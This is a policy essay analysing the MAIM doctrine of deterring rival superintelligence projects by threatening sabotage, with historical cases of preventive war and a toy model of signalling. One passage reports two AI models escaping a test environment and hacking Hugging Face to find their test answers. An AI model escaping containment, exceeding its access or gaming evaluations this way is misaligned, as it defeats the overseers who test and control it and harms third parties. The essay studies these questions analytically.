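A sceptic would say that these governments wanted a pretext and would have found another one. Russia's conduct supports this. When it did go to war with Georgia, in 2008, its officials said they were protecting Russian citizens and peacekeepers and stopping a genocide, and they hardly needed to invoke preemption. Losing one pretext will not restrain a government that has so many others.

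The reasoning behind preventive war is also much older than the Bush administration. Levy, a political scientist, notes that historians find it in many decisions to fight and that it is central to several theories of international conflict. When power shifts, a state that is falling behind may prefer to fight now because a rising rival cannot credibly promise to behave well once it is stronger, which theorists call the commitment problem. Any state in that position can work out the advantages of striking early.

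Similar dangers can also produce similar doctrines without any copying. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland scholar's study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, starts from the view that weapons of mass destruction that nobody can deter or defend against create a general need for preemption or preventive war. If so, Australia after the Bali bombings and Russia after the Beslan school siege were reacting to terrorism, as the United States had after September 11. History News Network's *The Coming Age of Preventive War* treats Russian vows to strike threats anywhere in the world, Ethiopia's invasion of Somalia and a Japanese debate about attacking North Korea as parts of one trend. But Ethiopia faced an Islamist movement next door and Japan faced North Korean missiles, so both might well have done and said the same if Bush had never published his strategy.

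The sceptic is probably right that the doctrine caused no war by America's rivals. None of the governments that borrowed it seems to have used force that it would otherwise have withheld. But the doctrine can still matter as a pretext. A justification that the United States has already endorsed may slightly reduce the consequences a government faces for using force, and it certainly makes American objections less convincing. When Sinha compared Pakistan with Iraq, American officials had to argue that the cases were different, whereas before 2002 they could simply have said that preventive war was wrong.

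This history also suggests how to recognise copying in the case of AI. If China claimed a right to disable foreign AI projects that threatened its survival, that would be weak evidence of copying, because Chinese strategists could reach the idea by themselves. The evidence would be stronger if they used details specific to the advocates' proposal, such as an intelligence recursion as the trigger, a ladder of responses, or the argument that a bid for dominance is itself aggression.

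### What Chinese and Russian writers have made of MAIM

There is little sign so far that rival governments are copying the doctrine. No prominent Chinese official, military or scholarly text seems to respond to MAIM by name, though a response could exist in a military journal that foreigners don't see, or under a different label. Chinese experts respond quickly to American documents they think matter. In *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals About China's Foreign-Policy Expert Ecosystem*, Li (2026) describes how think tanks, university centres and commentators began publishing reactions within hours of the White House's new strategy of December 2025 and filled Chinese-language platforms with them within days. That strategy was official policy and MAIM is a private proposal, which probably explains much of the difference. When Stokes's think-tank report attracted attention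 in August 2026, the Chinese news site Guancha condemned it and did not claim a matching right for China.

Ignorance is a less likely explanation, at least among scientists. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that many Chinese AI researchers, especially younger ones, follow the Western debate closely on X and elsewhere. It also notes that experts in China generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, so their silence doesn't necessarily mean they lack interest.

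In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology on which MAIM is built. They don't mention MAIM, but their paper is the nearest thing to a scholarly reply. They argue that nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large, conspicuous facilities, while AI spreads through open research and has uses that nobody can list in advance. They also reject the Cold War as a model, because the American and Chinese economies depend on each other in a way that the American and Soviet economies never did. Their leading American examples of the nuclear comparison are Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who had proposed arms control for AI.

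Even so, part of their argument resembles the objection to public advocacy. They accuse American hawks of deliberately promoting the Cold War version of the nuclear comparison to mobilise opinion against China. A frightened public can then make it politically risky for leaders to back down, which pushes them towards more aggressive policies. They also note that talk of nuclear-style controls reminds countries of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which denied nuclear-weapon status to states that had not yet tested a bomb. A comparison that Americans offer as a way to restrain AI might therefore encourage countries that are behind to race ahead before anyone writes the rules.

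Chinese writers do recommend matching American capabilities, though for other reasons. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, argue that American military AI makes a nuclear first strike more tempting and a crisis harder to control. They want China to build up its own AI-enabled forces, promote international rules and seek common ground with Washington. They are concerned with AI in weapons and command systems. Their article came out in the spring of 2025, when the capability race was already under way and too early for MAIM to have had much influence on it.

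Mazarr offers a simpler reason why Beijing might have no use for a sabotage doctrine. He writes that most reports on Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts do not expect China to suddenly fall hopelessly behind. They see a gradual competition, in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model, and in which open models that anyone can download will win influence abroad. Consistent with this, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, writing in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, points out that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, and describes a Chinese approach centred on applications and infrastructure. Di argues in *China's AI Strategy* that Beijing should use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

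A government that doesn't expect a decisive moment doesn't need a plan to attack just before one. Mazarr adds that this could change if a single clear threshold appeared, and MAIM's advocates are trying to persuade the world that one exists. If they persuaded Beijing, they would remove what may be the main reason China has not copied their doctrine.

Beijing also has diplomatic reasons for restraint. According to Xiao and colleagues, the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. A Chinese announcement about disabling American data centres would have clashed with that agreement, whatever the armed forces were preparing.

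Russian reactions appear to be even scarcer, although it would be unwise to conclude much from that. One of the few that is easy to find is *AI and Humanity* (2025), on Proza.ru, a site where anyone can publish prose. It has little bearing on Russian military thinking, since it is by an amateur writer who gave *Superintelligence Strategy* to GPT-4 and asked it to comment while pretending to be an AGI.

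### Chip controls and misjudged threats

The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hendrycks for a podcast released the day the paper came out, and later wrote up an objection he felt he had left implicit. In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, Wright doubts that the standoff would be stable, because its rules are vaguer than those of nuclear deterrence and each side's actions are easier to misread. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but a policy that one government regards as ordinary competition may look to the other like an attempt to cripple it.

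Wright gives the example of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang all support. He suspects Beijing finds these much more threatening than Washington realises, and he thinks the United States has historically been very bad at seeing how things look to its rivals. Such misjudgments are common between states and have helped start wars, but MAIM would work only if they were rare.

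Chinese scholarship gives him some support. Cai Cuihong (2025) writes in *超越"修昔底德陷阱"？* that American controls on chips and chip-making equipment have deepened Chinese anxiety about being throttled. She cites figures that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 percent and China's at about 14 percent, and describes how Huawei developed its own AI processors after losing access to American suppliers. Su and Jia also argue that blockades push their targets towards self-reliance. Qi Haotian (2025) argues more generally in *超越二元论* that countries that judge the risks of AI differently also differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the precautions they take, which makes friction more likely. These works don't establish what China's leaders think, but they suggest that Chinese scholars don't see the controls as routine trade policy.

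The controls began in 2022, well before the proposal to threaten sabotage, so Beijing's response to them is evidence of how it reacts to American conduct, not to American essays. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours denying China chips, preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres and discouraging heavy fortification. It applies the last two measures to both countries, but the danger is that a Chinese official who reads all three together might see one plan to keep China behind and leave it exposed.

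Wright is also worried about Taiwan, where TSMC makes the world's most advanced AI chips. China used to have access to these chips, so a war that wrecked the factories would have hurt China too. The American restrictions have mostly removed this reason for restraint. Wright adds that, by MAIM's own logic, wrecking the factories could become one of Beijing's aims if the United States drew close to AGI and China was clearly behind. Such an attack would sabotage American AI without striking American territory, and it might start a much larger war than a cyberattack on a data centre would.

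Governments could also mistake an accident for a hostile act. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian warns that this may become more common because AI malfunctions will be hard to tell from deliberate attacks. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes a case that could have been misread this way. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their tests. Hugging Face stopped them, and the two companies investigated together.

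If the models had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, OpenAI would have given the same explanation, and it would have been true. But officials in Beijing might have remembered that prominent Americans recommend covert sabotage that the victim could mistake for an accident, and wondered whether this was an example. Public advocacy could therefore do damage even if no government had adopted the doctrine, because it gives officials a reason to suspect that a real accident was deliberate. The advocates could answer that a known escalation ladder and a working hotline would help to clear up such confusion. That is true if the two governments have agreed on them, but the essays were published before any such agreement.

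### A right that rivals have from the start

Hendrycks and colleagues want rival governments to adopt MAIM, so the prospect of rivals copying it is a weak objection. The Bush administration's 2002 strategy claimed a right to strike first and told other countries not to abuse it. Imitation would have embarrassed that administration, but it is part of MAIM's design. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "any state's" bid for dominance and expect whichever rivals feel threatened to respond. Those rivals include Putin's Russia, which Hendrycks and Schmidt, in Time, give little chance of building superintelligence first.

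This makes their position more consistent than Bush's and less open to the charge of hypocrisy, but it also means accepting that rivals have the same right to attack. If the United States adopted MAIM as policy and China then disabled an American data centre during an intelligence recursion, Washington could object to the attack's timing or severity, but hardly to the principle. The right would also be more useful to whoever was behind. On Cai's figures for computing power, most projects near the threshold would be American, so a rule that applied equally to everyone would mainly license attacks on the United States. Russia, with no prospect of winning the race, would gain a justification for interfering in it and give up almost nothing.

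The more serious problem is that each state would judge for itself when the right applied. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten projects that they "perceived as imminent threats to their survival". Governments do act on their perceptions, but a rule based on perception would do little to limit them. The advocates' clearest trigger is an intelligence recursion, yet Beijing might perceive a threat to its survival much earlier, perhaps in a new round of chip controls or in a contract between an AI company and the Pentagon. It could then cite the American justification for an attack even though the American threshold had not been met.

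Bush's 2002 argument for preemption had the same weakness. North Korea, one of his rogue states, adopted only the general claim that Americans were not the only ones entitled to preempt. India kept the American criteria but judged for itself who met them. Sinha argued that Pakistan qualified because of its weapons of mass destruction, export of terrorism and lack of democracy. Washington, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, disagreed. MAIM's conditions are more elaborate than Bush's and depend on inspections that do not yet exist, so a rival could probably drop or stretch them even more easily.

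Copying the doctrine would be as stabilising as its advocates intend only if Washington and Beijing adopted the same threshold for an attack as well as the same right to attack preventively. They would have to negotiate that threshold, since two governments reading the same paper are unlikely to choose the same one. Until they do, a Chinese declaration endorsing MAIM in general terms would satisfy the advocates' hope for mutual deterrence, but many Americans would see it as the threat that critics had predicted.

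## The reply that stating known vulnerabilities makes deterrence work

A threat can deter a government only if the government knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will kill everyone on Earth if anybody attacks the country, but an American general orders an attack before the Soviets announce the machine. Similarly, a secret Chinese plan to wreck American data centres might stop a project, but it couldn't discourage anyone from starting one.

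### The case for speaking

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will want to sabotage a rival's superintelligence whatever anyone publishes. If so, keeping quiet leaves the impulse in place and makes it harder to manage. They think that rational states with no cooperative arrangements would be bound to escalate. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. To manage the impulse, they want governments to tell one another which projects they can't tolerate, respond to those projects in steps, and keep talking throughout.

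Another reason to speak early is that surprised governments miscalculate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time may be a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do or mean to do. This uncertainty is a reason to tell a rival in advance what would provoke an attack. But Kreps supports only the part of Hendrycks's case that concerns openness, because she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer, while he wants to prevent a race.

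The escalation ladder is meant to help officials interpret sabotage after it happens. Suppose engineers at an American company discover that somebody has corrupted a training run. If Washington and Beijing have never discussed sabotage, American officials have to guess whether this is a warning about the project, a failed theft or the start of an attack on Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge so that a limited act is understood as limited. Officials who knew the ladder could recognise the corrupted run as a low rung and ask Beijing what it wanted them to stop.

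For deterrence to work, each government needs to know that the others have recognized these vulnerabilities too. If Beijing isn't sure that Washington has noticed how exposed American projects are, it may expect the Americans to go ahead with a dangerous one, and prepare to attack early. A public statement removes the doubt, because everyone who reads it knows that the others could read it as well. The political scientist Michael Chwe similarly argued that Super Bowl advertising is expensive partly because advertisers are paying for viewers who know how many other people are watching.

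The US and Chinese governments could also create common knowledge by talking to each other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the lead-up to Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, when AI was among the topics for discussion. The main advantage of an essay is therefore that it doesn't require a meeting. That mattered more in March 2025, when hardly any officials were discussing superintelligence with their foreign counterparts, than it did eighteen months later.

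If this argument is right, the benefit could be large. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, points out that mutual deterrence slows both countries, while a country in a race tries to slow its rival and speed itself up. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the threat of sabotage alone might be enough to make countries police themselves.

### Why a threat needs a promise

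The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with a promise. A guard who threatens to shoot you if you take another step must also convince you that he won't shoot if you stop. If you expect him to shoot either way, you have no reason to stop.

A government considering an intelligence recursion would therefore have to expect sabotage if it goes ahead and expect rivals to leave its other AI projects alone if it doesn't. Much of the original proposal is about the promise not to sabotage those other projects. Inspections, for example, would let a country prove that it was not attempting a recursion.

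Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection to the promise from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND. A country that halts its project loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the project, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a country that races regardless. The country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and if it also refused to negotiate or be open about its work, everyone would know what it intended. Their suggestion that states tie the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, is a better answer. A country that complied would then give up far less than its whole project, because it would keep its data centres, its AI companies and a good chance of achieving much the same result more slowly.

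But that answer works only if the promise stays believable for a long time. A country that gives up recursion must trust its rival not to attack its slower project as well, perhaps years later. By then the project would be closer to superintelligence and, if the country had followed the advocates' advice, no better protected. No American president can bind the next one to that promise, and an essayist has no authority to make it.

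It is also not always clear which rung of the ladder an act belongs on. The original paper puts espionage at the bottom, below any sabotage. But a commenter on Wildeford's article, who evidently worked on the paper, wrote that stealing a model's weights is arguably a way of maiming a project, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. If people who know the proposal well can classify a theft as either espionage or sabotage, a frightened victim could easily take it for something worse than the thief intended.

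### Threats from people who cannot carry them out

In the 1990s James Fearon explained why governments discount each other's threats. A government that is bluffing wants to sound as determined as one that would fight, so threats that are easy to make reveal very little. A threat is informative only if making it has consequences a bluffer would not accept.

Fearon described two ways to make a threat credible. Leaders can tie their own hands with a public commitment that would be humiliating to abandon. They can also sink costs by spending money before a crisis, for example on a larger army. In his 1997 model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they also run a greater risk of war because backing down becomes so hard.

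Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have done neither. If China began a recursion and Washington did nothing, the three writers would look foolish, but no president would suffer for having ignored them. Beijing can learn almost nothing from their essays about whether the United States would attack. It wouldn't learn much from secret spending on cyberattacks either, since spending is a signal only if a rival sees it.

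Their defenders could reply that the authors are only pointing out a weakness, and that a stranger who tells you your front door is open doesn't have to prove his sincerity. This reply is good but incomplete. Anyone can check that large data centres are hard to hide and need a great deal of electricity, so private authors can help establish that sabotage is possible. But deterrence also depends on whether a saboteur would act, and only a government can supply good evidence of that.

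Even governments may have trouble reaching common knowledge by talking. Wildeford and Delaney expect this of the United States and China because they trust each other so little, and think the United States might mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff. They also wrote that MAIM was not yet widely understood and that the paper might not change this. The shortage of Chinese responses since then suggests that their doubt was justified.

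The essays might still persuade a president to make the threat, which would tie the president's hands in Fearon's sense. But no government had publicly adopted MAIM by late 2026. Until one does, the essays can promote stability only by informing people, while an argument that makes sabotage sound respectable can start to affect opinion as soon as people read it.

### Weaknesses that disappear when someone names them

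A government that wants a rival to fear its cyberattacks has to show or describe what it can do, and either one may help the rival stop those attacks. If American officials told Beijing which software flaw would let them corrupt a Chinese training run, Chinese engineers would fix the flaw. If the officials said they knew of a flaw but wouldn't say which one, Beijing would have no evidence beyond their word. Nuclear missiles are different because a country can test one publicly and its rivals still can't reliably shoot such missiles down.

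In *Conceal or Reveal?*, a 2019 article on secret military capabilities, Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that a state risks less by revealing a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and its rival would find it hard to respond. In the 1980s, for example, the US Navy said openly that it would hunt Soviet missile submarines early in a war. The Soviet Union couldn't quickly rebuild its submarines to be quieter, so the navy risked less by announcing its plan.

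Some weaknesses of AI projects, like the noise of those submarines, can persist through years of public discussion. An AI company can't easily do without its power lines and cooling equipment, or replace the few factories that make its chips. A software flaw is much easier to fix. It is therefore safer to discuss weaknesses that missiles or a blockade could exploit than those a hacker could exploit, which the company may fix once it hears of them. That is awkward for Hendrycks, who favours hacking and considers missile strikes needless.

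This reply is stronger because the essays describe poor security in general and don't explain how to break into a particular company. If security at most AI companies is as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, a saboteur has many ways in and would lose little if one were closed. Green and Long would expect a state in that situation to be more willing to reveal what it can do.

But a general warning may lead companies to improve their overall security, which they already have good reason to do because criminals and competitors also want their models. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if the leading projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, countries could threaten them only with missiles, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. A warning that companies took seriously could therefore leave countries with only the most violent option.

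Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their projects too heavily, partly to avoid this. A company could perhaps keep out ordinary criminals while leaving a superpower able to get in. But that would be a strange instruction to give a security team, and I doubt any law or contract currently requires anything like it.

### Whether anyone could tell when to attack

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that this kind of standoff would be stable only if each side could both see enough of the other's AI development and sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold, who wrote the AI Frontiers critique of MAIM, thinks neither the United States nor China can see enough.

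He worries about two kinds of mistake. American analysts might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. An attack would then start a needless conflict. The analysts might also miss a new kind of model, and China would reach superintelligence without interference.

One problem, Arnold argues, is that MAIM relies too heavily on watching computing power, chips and data centres. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than American companies were spending. Spies would also have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites, and allow for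 false information planted to make a project look less advanced, and a breakthrough might happen before anyone had understood their reports.

Wildeford adds that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A company can improve its systems a little at a time, and no single improvement would seem worth a war. He calls this a salami-slicing problem.

The paper's defenders say an intelligence recursion would be conspicuous enough to serve as a threshold. According to the reply in the comments under Wildeford's article, a recursion would probably last for months, and rivals could detect and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to be a useful threshold, but they distinguish a recursion from research in which AI only assists people.

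People who work in the laboratory can easily tell whether AI systems do all of the research or nearly all of it, but the two would look the same from a satellite. A spy or an inspector inside could also tell, so the threshold may be workable if countries accept inspections. It is much less useful before then, which is when the essays are supposed to make deterrence work.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows the exact threshold, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. Lawyers manage with words like "reasonable", and governments could likewise start with a vague line and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had crossed the line.

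The power grid is a weak example for two reasons. First, Booth and Reddie (2026) observe in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that the most successful deterrent threats leave no evidence. An undamaged grid looks the same whether America's rivals were afraid to attack it or never had a reason to. The second reason is more damaging to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar nuclear threat, from the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, to show why China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If a vague threat of nuclear retaliation protects American power plants, it also protects the ones that supply data centres, which are the kind of target Hendrycks prefers. The United States could then race with less fear of sabotage.

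Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the complaint about visibility by saying that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is partly true, since an American general who couldn't tell what Chinese laboratories were doing would worry even if nobody had ever written about sabotage. But Arnold also describes a spiral that depends on each side expecting the other to attack. Each side reasons that it had better strike first, because its rival will strike if the rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence.

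Schelling described something similar in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. Common knowledge is reassuring when it is about a line that people can avoid crossing, but here it makes things worse because it is about a danger that neither side can reduce.

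Arnold's spiral is probably weaker than Schelling's. Schelling's householder is safe once he has shot the burglar, but an American attack on Chinese data centres wouldn't stop Chinese hackers from attacking American ones unless it also disabled the hackers' equipment. American officials might still think the attack worthwhile if they feared Chinese superintelligence more than losing their own project.

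Michael Mazarr makes a broader objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence by relying on first strikes. He adds that it gives countries a reason to hurry, because one that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent the attack meant to stop it.

### An example with invented numbers

Public advocacy may better inform a leading country about the danger of racing and also make its rival more willing to attack. A small model shows how these effects could combine.

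Suppose one country leads in AI and a rival is deciding whether to sabotage it. If the leader achieves dominance, the rival loses *D* = 100 units of whatever it values. An attack always works, but the rival loses *C* = 40 units by attacking, which include the danger of retaliation and condemnation by other governments. The rival thinks there is a probability *p* that dominance is near, so it expects to lose *p* × *D* if it waits. It attacks when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, which happens when *p* is greater than *C*/*D*, or 0.4.

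The rival can't see the leader's project clearly. If the leader races, *p* may be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and it is above 0.4 in 60 percent of cases. If the leader holds back, *p* may be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and it is above 0.4 in only 20 percent of cases. The chance of attack is therefore 60 percent with racing and 20 percent with restraint. (The 20 percent consists of false alarms of the kind that Arnold fears.)

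Suppose also that the leader races whenever it thinks an attack on a racing project is less than 50 percent likely. If it underestimates its rival and guesses 30 percent, it will race and face an actual risk of 60 percent. If someone convinces it of the true figure, it will hold back and the risk will fall to 20 percent. This is the best case for the reply, because information alone has cut the risk of attack by two thirds, without any change in the rival's strength or hostility.

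Suppose the same advocacy also makes sabotage more respectable, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, and so lowers *C* from 40 to 25. The rival will then attack whenever *p* is above 0.25, which happens 75 percent of the time if the leader races and 50 percent of the time if it holds back. The risk still falls from 60 to 50 percent for a leader that would have raced out of ignorance but now holds back, but it rises from 20 to 50 percent for a leader that would have held back anyway.

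Whether advocacy reduces the danger overall depends on which kind of leader is reading. If *q* is the chance that the leader would have raced out of ignorance, the risk without advocacy is 60*q* + 20(1 − *q*) percent. With advocacy it is 50 percent. The two are equal when *q* is 0.75, so the advocates would have to be at least three-quarters sure that the leader was about to make this mistake. The answer changes a good deal with the size of the fall in *C*:

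| Cost of attacking after the advocacy | Risk if the leader holds back | Risk if the leader races | Advocacy reduces the danger if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no change) | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| 35 | 30% | 65% | 25% |
| 30 | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| 25 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 20 | 60% | 80% | never |

The rival would become equally willing to attack if *C* stayed at 40 and *D* rose to 160, since 40/160 is also 0.25. An author can have this effect without defending sabotage, by persuading the rival that losing the race would be much worse than it had thought. Fearon's argument that a nuclear-armed country would remain very hard to conquer or coerce has the opposite effect. If it persuaded the rival that *D* was only 50, the rival would attack a racing leader 20 percent of the time and never attack one that held back.

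Assurances can matter even more than the cost of attacking. If inspections were good enough that *p* never rose above 0.25 when the leader was holding back, the risk under restraint would be zero even with *C* at 25. Schelling's promise removes the risk in this case, but it depends on actual inspections, which the essays can only recommend.

There is some evidence that beliefs like *p* and *D* affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports that in a series of RAND exercises about the American response to AGI, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Karl Mueller likewise argues in Kreps and colleagues' volume that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than how close it really is.

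### What the model leaves out

Learning the true risk of attack restrains the leader in this example only because the invented risk is above 50 percent. Delaney's guesses put the chance that China would expect to lose its power and then seriously damage American AI development at about 42 percent. A leader that believed this and followed the rule in the example would race. If it had previously feared a 70 percent chance of attack, accurate information would have made it less careful.

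The leader's rule is also too simple, because it leaves out the danger that remains when the leader holds back. With *C* at 40, restraint reduces the risk by 40 percentage points, from 60 to 20, but with *C* at 25 the reduction is only 25 points, from 75 to 50. A leader that noticed this might decide that restraint was no longer worthwhile. Advocacy would then have raised the risk to 75 percent.

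Some attacks have much worse consequences for the attacker than others. A covert cyberattack that nobody can trace brings little condemnation, so advocacy can hardly reduce it further. A missile strike on Chinese or American soil could start a major war, and a more tolerant public would do little to offset that risk. Advocacy seems most likely to reduce the consequences of something in between, perhaps an open cyberattack that does a lot of damage but kills nobody.

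Attacks also fail. Wildeford points out that companies can rebuild data centres or move a model's training elsewhere. This should make a rival more reluctant to launch an expensive attack. But Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would need very little investment, and that a country may as well try a cheap attack, even one with only a tiny chance of success.

The rival may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy what it needed and put the technology to better use. In that case, Beijing would want American research to continue, and neither a public threat nor a lower *C* would make much difference.

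The example includes one leader, one rival and one decision. In practice the United States and China would face similar choices repeatedly. Each could be ahead in some areas and behind in others, and each could respond to a threat by hiding its work. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the two countries as a series of interactions. Repetition could support the advocates' argument, since a country that held back several times might earn some trust, but one false alarm might destroy that trust for years.

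Finally, the example counts every attack as bad and leaves out what happens when nobody attacks. If a racing country were about to lose control of a superintelligence, sabotage might be the best thing that could happen to it. Someone who thinks this is likely could reasonably accept a higher risk of attack in exchange for a lower risk of racing. That person should still want the leader to hold back, and would have the same reason to worry if advocacy made holding back less safe.

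## What earlier threats of preventive attack did

An example with invented numbers can show how a threat might restrain or provoke a rival, but not which happens more often. Governments have considered preventive attacks on one another's weapons programmes since the 1940s, sometimes after public argument and sometimes in near-total secrecy. For each of the best-known cases, we can ask who spoke, whether their government adopted the idea, how the target responded and whether an attack followed.

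| Case | Who spoke in public | Did their government adopt the idea? | How the target responded | Did an attack follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | A philosopher, a navy secretary, a general | No | Carried on with its bomb programme | No |
| United States and China, 1961–64 | Mainly one columnist | Studied it secretly, then declined | Tested a bomb | No |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Soviet broadcasters and officials | Yes, as a threat | Prepared for war and agreed to talks | No |
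| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Few people before the attack | Yes | Started a secret weapons programme | Yes |
| Israel, United States and Iran, to 2026 | Presidents, prime ministers and outside advocates | Yes | Buried facilities, negotiated, then expanded its programme | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 |

### American talk of war with the Soviet Union

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic bombs, and some people wanted it to use that advantage before it ran out. One was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison in 1918 for opposing the First World War. He thought the West should threaten Stalin with war unless he accepted an international authority to control atomic energy. Russell spent years denying that he had favoured preventive war, but admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959. He said he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that nobody can make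 such a threat without being ready to carry it out. His plan had much in common with MAIM, since he also hoped a threat would lead to international controls and not war. The British government did not adopt it.

In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech, and President Truman reprimanded him. Days later Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The air force suspended him. On 1 September Truman said on the radio that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

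American planners also had practical objections. NSC-68, a secret strategy review from that April, warned that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. Interest in preventive war continued after Truman's speech. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. In August 1954 he told reporters that he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and his administration soon ruled it out in its basic security policy.

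Talk of preventive attack probably made little difference to the Soviet bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his scientists tested their first bomb a year before Matthews spoke.

This case counts against the claim that advocacy makes preventive attack respectable, because Truman responded by restating the norm against it. But he had to respond, because Matthews and Anderson worked for him and Moscow might otherwise have concluded that they were speaking for him. No president has to disown an essay by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, so official silence about MAIM doesn't mean official approval.

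### The secret plans against China's bomb

The Kennedy administration discussed an attack on China mostly in private. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to reconstruct the debate. By January 1963 Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable, and he talked to advisers about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy its nuclear facilities. That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave him options ranging from diplomatic pressure through sabotage, blockade and conventional bombing to a tactical nuclear weapon.

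Kennedy hoped for Soviet help. In July his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Nikita Khrushchev in Moscow, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly so far inland without being shot down.

The public heard a simpler version that autumn, when the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China from getting the bomb, and that force would be "technically easy", needing only a "few rather small bangs". In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

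Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did more than anyone to reduce enthusiasm for attacking China's nuclear program. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, and in April 1964 he finished a study of ways to attack. He thought an attack would delay the bomb by perhaps four or five years. China would then rebuild, probably underground and with better air defences, and the Americans might not know about all the targets.

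He was right to worry about the targets. American analysts were convinced that China's first bomb would use plutonium, probably from a reactor they thought they had found at Baotou. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant the CIA believed was behind schedule. Commandos who destroyed Baotou would have left Lanzhou untouched. Spies looking for the decisive AI laboratory could make a similar mistake.

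In September 1964 another official, William Bundy, suggested that the secretary of state hint at preventive action in a speech. Johnson objected that a warning could help China foil an attack, and would raise fears abroad of war and give Beijing a justification for its bomb. His objection resembles the present one to public advocacy, although he was worried about a statement by a cabinet member. Eleven days later President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

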